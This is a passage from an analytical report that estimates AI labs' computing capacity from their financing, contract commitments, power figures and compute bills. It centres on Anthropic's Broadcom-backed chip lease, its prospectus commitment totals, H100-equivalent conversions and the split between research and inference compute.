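| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

The SPV repays A1 and A2 before B. If Anthropic stopped paying while the SPV owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks then sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of it and Broadcom would make up the missing $10 billion. The B lenders would get nothing, because they would recover money only if the racks sold for more than $30 billion. Broadcom's exposure has a reported limit of $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. Broadcom can also take over the lease. As a supplier of the chips, it gains from a deal that might not otherwise have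 happened on this scale.

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Hutcheson treats this amount as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid first.

The lenders and Anthropic both spread their payments over time. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, and Hutcheson expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If the rent repaid the whole debt in equal instalments over five years, at an average interest rate of 6%, Anthropic would owe about $8.2 billion a year. Its first-year payment would therefore be less than a quarter of the price of the $34.5 billion of hardware it gets to use.

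Paying rent with the Broadcom notes delays the cash payments further but adds interest. At the usual 9% rate, compounded quarterly, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. Rijo found that the rate rises to 13% for notes Anthropic issues during a breach of the agreement.

### Five data centres for the chips

The chips also need data centers to house them. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, measured as power for the computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. The last column divides the debt by the capacity.

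| Project | Sponsor | Capacity | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20bn | $8.5bn |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73bn | $8.4bn |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30bn | $7.7bn |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25bn | $13.3bn |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70bn | $13.3bn |

Google acts as a guarantor, as Broadcom does in the chip lease. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. The debt still pays 7.75%, two points more than the A2 tranche of the chip lease. Hutcheson suggests that investors are charging more because construction could be delayed and Google's support is limited. Google's guarantee takes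 effect only when the lease on a building begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building.

The chip lease and the five projects together involve $49.7 billion of debt. Before 2026, Anthropic had raised only about $30.3 billion from investors in total, and its revenue run rate was below $9 billion when it announced this programme in November 2025. None of this debt appears in a list of funding rounds, so an analyst who estimated Anthropic's future compute from its rounds alone would have missed more than a gigawatt of chips.

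But Anthropic will use its cash and revenue to pay the rent that repays the lenders, so adding the debt to its cash would double-count, as it would with the Broadcom notes.

### Reconciling the totals in Anthropic's prospectus

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute over future years. In its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic promises to spend a minimum total and pays the difference if it spends less. The Google contract runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and the Amazon contract from May 2026 to April 2036. The Microsoft contract, which began in November 2026, lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean estimates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year, and notes that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity.

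Anthropic filed several versions of its prospectus in the autumn of 2026, and articles about them give totals from $518 billion to over $900 billion.

| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | $518bn | Contracts with six suppliers, from a confidential draft |
| October 26 | $542–567bn | $417bn of contracts plus $125–150bn of estimated later spending |
| October 28 | about $800bn | Mowshowitz's reading of the October 26 version |
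| November 2 | $895.4bn | Purchase commitments and leases, with some payments as late as 2045 |
| November 10 | $900.9bn | The same items, updated |
| November 14 | $671.5bn | Contracts in an outside tracker |

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, breaks down the September figure. It lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion for leases connected with Broadcom, a subtotal of $413.7 billion. Up to $84.5 billion for xAI and at least $20 billion for AMD bring the total to $518.2 billion. Reuters reported that about 80% of the money was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and the first four items make up 79.8% of the total. Most of the remainder is the xAI contract, which can be cancelled with 90 days' notice. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*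 gives almost the same total.

Forlini and Mowshowitz give totals from the October 26 prospectus that differ by more than $200 billion. Forlini reported $542 to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz gives $800 billion. Forlini separately mentioned $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX. If her total excludes those two sums, adding them gives $788 to $813 billion, which would match Mowshowitz's figure. Forlini also dated the $417 billion to a single deal signed on December 31, 2025. That date cannot be right if the figure includes the Google and Amazon contracts, which the companies signed in March and April 2026.

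The total rose by $377 billion between the September draft and the November 2 version. Larger contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for at most about $60 billion. The rest probably reflects new agreements and a wider definition. The November total covers leases as well as purchases, including leases on facilities that have not opened, and it runs for almost twenty years instead of about ten. It rose by only $5.5 billion from November 2 to November 10, so the definition seems to have stayed the same after November 2.

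The largest total, $895.4 billion, excludes another $150 to $175 billion of expected payments under agreements without a fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Sean identifies $125 to $150 billion of such payments as being for Google chips for 2028 to 2031. The total does include $213.8 billion under agreements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance, a site and regulatory approval. Without those agreements, the total is $681.6 billion.

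The outside tracker in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts contracts at face value and "up to" deals at their maximum. It classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Anthropic can still leave the three non-cancellable cloud contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

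The best of these totals for estimating compute is the latest one from the company itself, with the conditional part shown separately. The September and November figures measure different things, so comparing them directly would misleadingly suggest that Anthropic's computing plans grew by 73% in five weeks.

### From commitments to gigawatts

The $900.9 billion total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers nineteen years, so it does not measure the chips Anthropic has today. The article's schedule allows a rough division of the total by period.

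| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | $30bn |

Less than 8% of the total is due in the first year. Even that is a steep increase from the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $39 billion on an annual basis. Anthropic has not yet signed most of its contracts for the years after 2030, so the fall in those years doesn't mean it plans to shrink.

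Converting the yearly amounts into capacity requires knowing what a gigawatt costs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate is for a site that a large American cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia GB200 servers, and the gigawatt counts only power for the computing equipment. Epoch AI's model also spreads the purchase price, with interest, into equal yearly payments over the equipment's life. The yearly payment is 24% of the price for servers and networking and 13% for buildings. Adding operating costs gives about $8.5 billion a year. These figures imply that servers and networking account for roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion.

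The servers' lifespan affects the yearly cost more than anything about the building does. The cost rises to about $13 billion if they have to be replaced after three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. At the prices and usage in the model, a gigawatt of equipment and its cooling use about $590 million of electricity a year, or 7% of the total yearly cost.

Epoch AI earlier estimated a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Both figures describe the same kind of site, so a cost per gigawatt is only useful if readers know which kind of power it covers. Anthropic's deals roughly agree with the newer model. The leased chips cost $24 billion per gigawatt if they fill all 1.43 gigawatts of the five sites, and up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt if they need only a little over one gigawatt.

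A lab that rents computing capacity also pays the supplier's profit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, the midpoint, OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, about 50% more than the owner's cost. This price is approximate because the real average depends on when in the year the capacity arrived.

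Anthropic's contract with Amazon commits it to spending at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. That would rent about 0.85 gigawatts at $13 billion per gigawatt per year, or 1.3 gigawatts at Amazon's likely cost of $8.5 billion. Dividing the full $110 billion by the $38 billion price of the initial equipment for one gigawatt gives 2.9 gigawatts, which overstates the capacity because the contract also has to cover replacement servers, electricity, interest and Amazon's profit.

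According to inter.capital, the same contract secures up to 5 gigawatts. At $13 billion per gigawatt a year, that much capacity would use up the entire $110 billion in about 20 months. Amazon designs the chips and may charge much less for them, but it is unlikely to charge only a sixth as much. More likely, the $110 billion minimum is far below what Anthropic would pay if it used all 5 gigawatts, although headlines often present it as the price of that capacity.

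Dividing Anthropic's total commitments of $900.9 billion by $38 billion per gigawatt, using the same method, gives an estimate of 24 gigawatts, more than twelve times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The $70.7 billion due in the first year would rent about 5.4 gigawatts at $13 billion per gigawatt. Even this lower figure is an average over a future year and assumes all of the money goes on capacity that is already running.

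### OpenAI's announced commitments

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so information about its contracts comes mostly from its suppliers and its own announcements. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030.

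The $600 billion total is less than half of the $1.4 trillion total, but it also covers fewer years. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years to 2030 is $120 billion a year, a reduction of about a third. The true reduction could be smaller, because spending rises over time and more of the larger total would have fallen after 2030.

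By November 2026, AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion. Anthropic accounts for $110 billion of that, leaving $138 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's first Amazon contract, from November 2025, was for $38 billion, so some commitments have grown while the overall target shrank. Altman's $1.4 trillion figure probably included plans with chip makers that had not become binding contracts, and AIStockWire's count excludes such plans.

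Anthropic's contract total is better evidence of future compute than OpenAI's larger one, because the contracts that make up most of OpenAI's total have no disclosed cancellation terms. OpenAI's near-term spending is clearer, since its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about a fifteenth of its contract total.

### Whether finance, chips or power limits growth

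If labs could always borrow against future rent, funding would be a poor guide to how fast their compute can grow. Hutcheson argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on that growth. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's programme, including $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, and much of the total came before the company's revenue rose sharply. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026, which should make the next loans easier to get. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip lease as the first transaction on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

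The evidence for the first gigawatt is strong, but it is harder to extend to twenty gigawatts. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of debt for between 1 and 1.43 gigawatts. At the same ratio, twenty gigawatts would need $420 to $600 billion of guarantees. Lenders might accept fewer guarantees after they have seen several years of payments, as Hutcheson expects, but by 2028 they will have seen only two years of them. The deals that closed also provide no information about the loans that investors refused.

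Anthropic's behaviour supports Hutcheson's view for 2026. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of the quarter in which it bought the $5 billion of expensive short-term computing that Rijo reported. A company with that much money pays a premium because it cannot get enough capacity on ordinary terms. Epoch AI found that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026, and KSL reported that Anthropic told investors demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

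Chips and power both contribute to the shortage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and has "almost a monopoly", Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University told Axios. Memory is also scarce, or at least expensive. Epoch AI estimates that its share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% to 63% in about two years. Electricity is cheap relative to the servers, so its price will not stop a project, but a large grid connection can take years to arrange. Anthropic and Fluidstack therefore work with several developers that each already had a site with power and permits.

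A lab with plenty of cash may still not get the computing capacity it needs if its suppliers run short of money. According to Radar Digital, some of Anthropic's suppliers need outside loans to buy chips and build facilities, and the company warns that capacity could be late, reduced or never delivered if those loans become unavailable. The largest suppliers are also spending nearly everything they earn. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Radar Digital reported in October that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale to pay for AI.

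Lenders and suppliers depend on the labs' revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills are fixed. Anthropic's committed payments average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, which is 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth. If so, the commitments are evidence of what Anthropic thinks it could afford in a bad year, though a company forecasting during a boom may misjudge how bad a year can get.

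In the longer run, the world's supply of AI compute limits the labs' growth, however much funding any one lab raises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so labs could grow faster than the industry by taking capacity from other users. If the two labs started with a combined 20% share and both kept growing fourfold a year while the world's compute grew threefold, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and considers this feasible only if AI dramatically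 speeds up economic growth.

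## Estimating how much compute a lab has

Contracts and loans show how much compute a lab may have in a few years. An outsider can estimate what it has now from the electrical power its chips can draw or from what it pays for them. Both figures are known for OpenAI in 2025, so one method can be checked against the other. Both methods are meant to cover all the compute a lab can use for research and inference, whoever owns the chips.

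### From power to chips

OpenAI gave its capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Power rose 9.5-fold over the two years and computing capacity rose 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The conversion starts from how much computing a megawatt supports with each kind of chip, about 690 H100e for the H100 and 1,210 for the GB200. The older A100 draws 813 watts in its server, and Epoch AI adds about 14% for other computing equipment. The A100 has only a third of the H100's 8-bit speed, so a megawatt of A100s comes to about 340 H100e.

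OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. It rents mostly on long contracts, so a chip it began using in 2023 was probably still running in 2025. Epoch AI therefore converts the power OpenAI added each year into H100 equivalents (H100e), assuming the new chips had the same mix as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier. Dividing the H100e added by the power added roughly indicates the mix that results from this assumption.

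| Period | Power added | H100e added | H100e per megawatt | Mix that fits, by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | 515 | Half A100, half H100 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | 283,000 | 708 | Nearly all H100 and the similar H200 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 1,357,000 | 1,044 | About two-thirds GB200 and similar, the rest H100 and H200 |

Using a single conversion rate for all years would produce large errors. For example, applying the late-2025 rate of 945 H100e per megawatt to the 200 megawatts of 2023 gives 189,000 H100e, which is 84% too high.

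Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment. If they cover whole buildings, the total for 2025 falls to just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. Rounding could also put each power figure off by up to 50 megawatts. That is less than 3% of the 2025 figure, but the "0.2 gigawatts" for 2023 could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so OpenAI's tripling of power in 2024 could have been anything from a 2.2-fold to a 4.3-fold rise.

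### From a bill to chips

The spending method needs one division:

average H100e = spending ÷ (hours × price per H100e-hour)

At $2 per H100e-hour, OpenAI's reported bill of about $16 billion for 2025 pays for an average of about 910,000 H100e over the year's 8,760 hours. The power method's figure of 1.74 million is nearly twice as high, but it is the total on the last day of a year in which OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled.

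The power figures also give an average capacity for the year. If capacity grows at a steady percentage rate from A to B, its average over the period is (B − A) ÷ ln(B/A), where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e gives an average of about 900,000, within 2% of the estimate from the bill. The midpoint of the two year-end figures, 1.06 million, would be too high, because capacity growing this way is below the midpoint for most of the year.

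The close match depends partly on the choice of $2 as the price. At $1.50, the bill would have covered 1.22 million H100e, 35% more than the estimate from power, and at $3 it would have covered 610,000, about a third less. A fairer test is to calculate the price at which the two methods agree, which is $2.03. That price would be $2.48 if OpenAI's year-end capacity were at the low end of Epoch AI's range, and $1.76 if it were at the high end.

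OpenAI could plausibly have paid any of these prices. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis found prices equivalent to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour on longer contracts. OpenAI was still paying for chips it had rented earlier at higher prices, and a cloud bill can include storage and other services, so $2 per H100e-hour is a reasonable average.

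The same test gives a worse match for 2024. OpenAI's reported bill was $6.8 billion, while its year-end power figures imply an average of 214,000 H100e. The two agree only at about $3.60 per H100e-hour, well above the market price of an H100. A100s cost more per unit of 8-bit speed, which explains part of the gap. The rounded power figures or uneven growth during the year may explain more.

In its own version of the spending method, Epoch AI estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at each year-end and divides that rate by prices at the time.

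| OpenAI, H100e | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74m (1.24–2.17m) | 1.64m (1.14–2.41m) |

Epoch AI relies on the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power at the end of each year, whereas an annual bill doesn't show whether spending rose early or late in the year. Most other labs have made no such disclosure.

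### Five labs at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025. The last column divides the top of each 90% range by the bottom.

| Lab | H100e | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
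| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so Google DeepMind could easily have more compute.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it installed. Its Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, about 276,000 H100e in all. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 added another 278,000. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about rented capacity and when the next 110,000 chips started running. A version of the model in Epoch AI's documentation gives a total of 635,000 instead of 615,000, which is well inside the range.

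**Anthropic.** The capacity figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor. In a memo to investors in the spring of 2026, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 750 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, which deliver about 980. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which over 1,380 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

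Anthropic's cloud spending suggests it has less compute than the memo implies. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, but the memo puts its power at nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. At $2 per H100e-hour, $6.8 billion would buy an average of 390,000 H100e over the year. If Anthropic's compute grew at a constant percentage rate from Epoch AI's estimate of 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million, it would have averaged 560,000, which matches the spending only at a price of about $1.40 per H100e-hour.

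Bias cannot explain why OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's capacity is higher than the one implied by the bill. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it had far more compute than Anthropic, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Late growth and cheap chips are better explanations, and there is some evidence of both. Epoch AI estimates that a single campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e by December, more than the average capacity that the bill would cover at $2. Anthropic also rents many Amazon and Google chips, which tend to cost less than Nvidia's for the same speed.

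An announcement from Anthropic supports the general size of the estimate. In April 2026, the company wrote that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips (Anthropic, 2026). Each is about 0.66 H100e, so these chips alone came to at least 650,000 H100e. Anthropic was also renting Nvidia and Google chips.

**Google DeepMind.** Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google owns, but not how many DeepMind uses. Epoch AI starts from the 4.98 million H100e that Google has and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. DeepMind's compute use falls in both halves. The Cloud half includes business use of DeepMind's Gemini models as well as chips rented to outside customers, and the rest includes DeepMind's research and consumer products along with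 search, maps and advertising.

Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. That is 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e, though DeepMind's share could be from about a third to two-thirds. SemiAnalysis puts DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's compute. Adding consumer products could bring DeepMind's share above half and leave little compute for Google's other internal uses.

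The spending method is weak for DeepMind because there is no separate figure for its spending. The nearest item in Alphabet's accounts, "Alphabet-level activities", came to $16.76 billion in 2025. This is mainly shared AI research, but it also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so its cost may be below $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.76 billion went to compute at $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind would have had an average of nearly a million H100e for research alone. This supports a large estimate of DeepMind's compute but doesn't narrow the range much.

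**Meta Superintelligence Labs.** Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 1.72 million were running. Many of them run the systems that select posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would support this core business, but it later spent heavily on recruiting AI researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI assigns about half of the running chips to the lab, with a range of 33 to 80%, and calls this choice "pretty rough". It adds about 90,000 H100e for capacity that Meta may have rented from cloud companies.

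Even if Epoch AI knew exactly how many chips Google and Meta were running, its estimate of each lab's compute could still change by a factor of two or more, depending on the lab's share of those chips.

### Newer evidence from 2026

The estimates for individual labs date from 9 September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* showed no later update at the end of November. These estimates describe capacity at the end of 2025, so any figure for late 2026 has to come from bills, contracts and forecasts.

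Anthropic's prospectus gives the best figure for a lab's compute bill. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $9,863 million in the third quarter of 2026 (2,208 hours), up 77% from the second. The table applies the spending method to this bill and to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026, with OpenAI's 2025 bill for comparison.

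| Bill | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: $16bn | 1.22m H100e | 0.91m | 0.61m |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026: $9.9bn | 2.98m | 2.23m | 1.49m |
| OpenAI, 2026 plan: $50bn | 3.81m | 2.85m | 1.90m |

Anthropic's average for the quarter was therefore about 1.5 to 3 million H100e. Even $2 is probably too low a price for half of the bill, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic rented at a premium. SpaceX received almost the same amount, $5,028 million, that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic.

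Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than twice the $2 usually assumed. If Anthropic paid the same rate for its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, it got only about 500,000 H100e. The remaining $4.9 billion would buy another 1.1 million at $2 per H100e-hour, making the total 1.6 million instead of 2.2 million.

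Adding up known sites suggests that 1.6 million is slightly too low. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. The Indiana campus then grew by about 200,000 in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000. That makes 1.67 million, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 or any new chips from Google. If the short-term price is right, the long-term contracts probably cost less than $2 per H100e-hour.

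Power capacity provides a check on the estimate. In its memo, OpenAI forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With steady growth from 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic would have had 2.2 to 2.7 gigawatts by mid-August, the middle of the quarter. At 865 H100e per megawatt, that is 1.9 to 2.3 million H100e. An average of around 2 million H100e is therefore consistent with the bill, the sites and the forecast, though none of them is precise.

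The "compute and infrastructure" expense line may include more than working AI chips. It could also cover storage, networks, ordinary processors and rent on data centres that Anthropic is still filling. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models and keep a share of the revenue. Their share came to $360 million in 2025, and Anthropic records it as an expense, some or all of which may be in this line. Excluding any of these costs would lower the estimate.

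Epoch AI cites much higher outside forecasts, in which OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If Anthropic had been growing steadily towards 5.5 gigawatts, it would have had about 2.9 million H100e in mid-August and paid an average price of about $1.60. That price seems low, because half of the bill went on expensive short-term compute. The memo's figure of 3 to 4 gigawatts is more consistent with the bill, unless a lot of capacity arrived in the last months of the year.

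Epoch AI inferred from the same forecasts that OpenAI's compute would roughly quadruple again, to about 7 million H100e. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI would average 3.8 million H100e over the year, and its planned $50 billion would pay for that only at $1.50 per H100e-hour. That price is low for a year in which rents rose by about 30%, so 7 million is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

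### Growth in spending and in capacity

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, a reported $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's spending grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, and the company plans to roughly triple it in 2026.

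An annualised quarter can differ widely from a year's actual spending. Anthropic's third-quarter bill annualises to $39 billion, which is 78% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. But Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and if its fourth quarter matched its third, the year's total would be about $29 billion, or 57% of OpenAI's plan.

Capacity normally grows faster than spending because each generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates the improvement at about 30% a year. If spending triples and chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective, capacity grows 3.9 times, close to OpenAI's fourfold growth in 2025.

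This rule works only while rental prices follow the cost of the chips, which they stopped doing in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter ran at 5.8 times its 2025 level. If it had around 2 million H100e that quarter, against an average of 560,000 in 2025, its capacity grew only about 3.5-fold. Multiplying 2025 capacity by 5.8 for the growth in spending and by 1.3 for better chips would have given 4.2 million H100e, about twice the likely figure.

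The error could soon reverse. Anthropic expects its own leased data centres to replace the short-term compute at lower cost, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its bill could then level off, or even fall for a quarter, while its capacity kept growing.

According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The large labs therefore cannot all keep growing their compute fourfold a year for long.

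### Four ways to count the wrong chips

Counting the chips a company owns instead of those its lab uses can produce the largest error. Crediting DeepMind with every chip Google owned at the end of 2025 would overstate its compute about threefold. The same error is now possible with SpaceX. Its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's own lab could use only about 1.1 million after subtracting Anthropic's share. Google was due to rent another 280,000 from October.

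Chip sales figures can also include chips that aren't running yet. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million of these were running by then, and if it took two quarters, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Problems with a new product can lengthen the delay. For example, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations in early 2025.

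The delay matters most when deliveries jump. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to about 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but with a two-quarter delay, some of the chips would not run until early 2027.

A lab's compute can be counted with or without the chips that run its models on partners' clouds. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and OpenAI's power figures probably exclude them. Anthropic does pay for the chips that run its models on partners' clouds, so its estimate includes them, at roughly a tenth of its compute in 2025. Including Microsoft's chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, raising it from about 1.5 times Anthropic's to as much as 1.8 times. It is better to leave them out when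 estimating training runs, because OpenAI cannot move those chips to research.

H100e also measure peak arithmetic speed, but chips with the same peak can do different amounts of useful work. Inference often has to wait for data from memory, so a chip with faster memory can serve more users. According to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), worldwide 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold. H100e can therefore understate how quickly a lab's ability to serve customers is growing.

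## Estimating the size of the training runs a lab can afford

Anthropic had around two million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, but far fewer were available for training its next model. To get from a lab's total compute to the size of a training run, an outsider has to estimate how much of the total goes to research rather than inference, and then how much of the research compute goes to final training runs.

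### How much goes to research

The figures outsiders see for the split between research and inference are usually in dollars. In the table, inference means serving customers, and running models during post-training counts as research.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.5bn | $8.8bn | 46% |
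| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6bn or more | under $3bn | over two-thirds |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

**OpenAI.** The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and added this to the training cost to get $5 billion. The assumption has little effect on the split between inference and everything else. Training and research compute would together make up 69% of the total if OpenAI had not spread the research cost, and 77% if it had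 spread it over three years.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) works backwards from revenue to estimate what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion and reportedly kept 33% of it after paying for inference, so inference cost about $8.8 billion. Subtracting that from the $16.3 billion compute bill in Epoch AI's documentation leaves $7.5 billion for research. Epoch AI's forecast during 2025 was about $9 billion, which would make research 55% of the bill. The evidence is only precise enough to put research at about half of compute spending.

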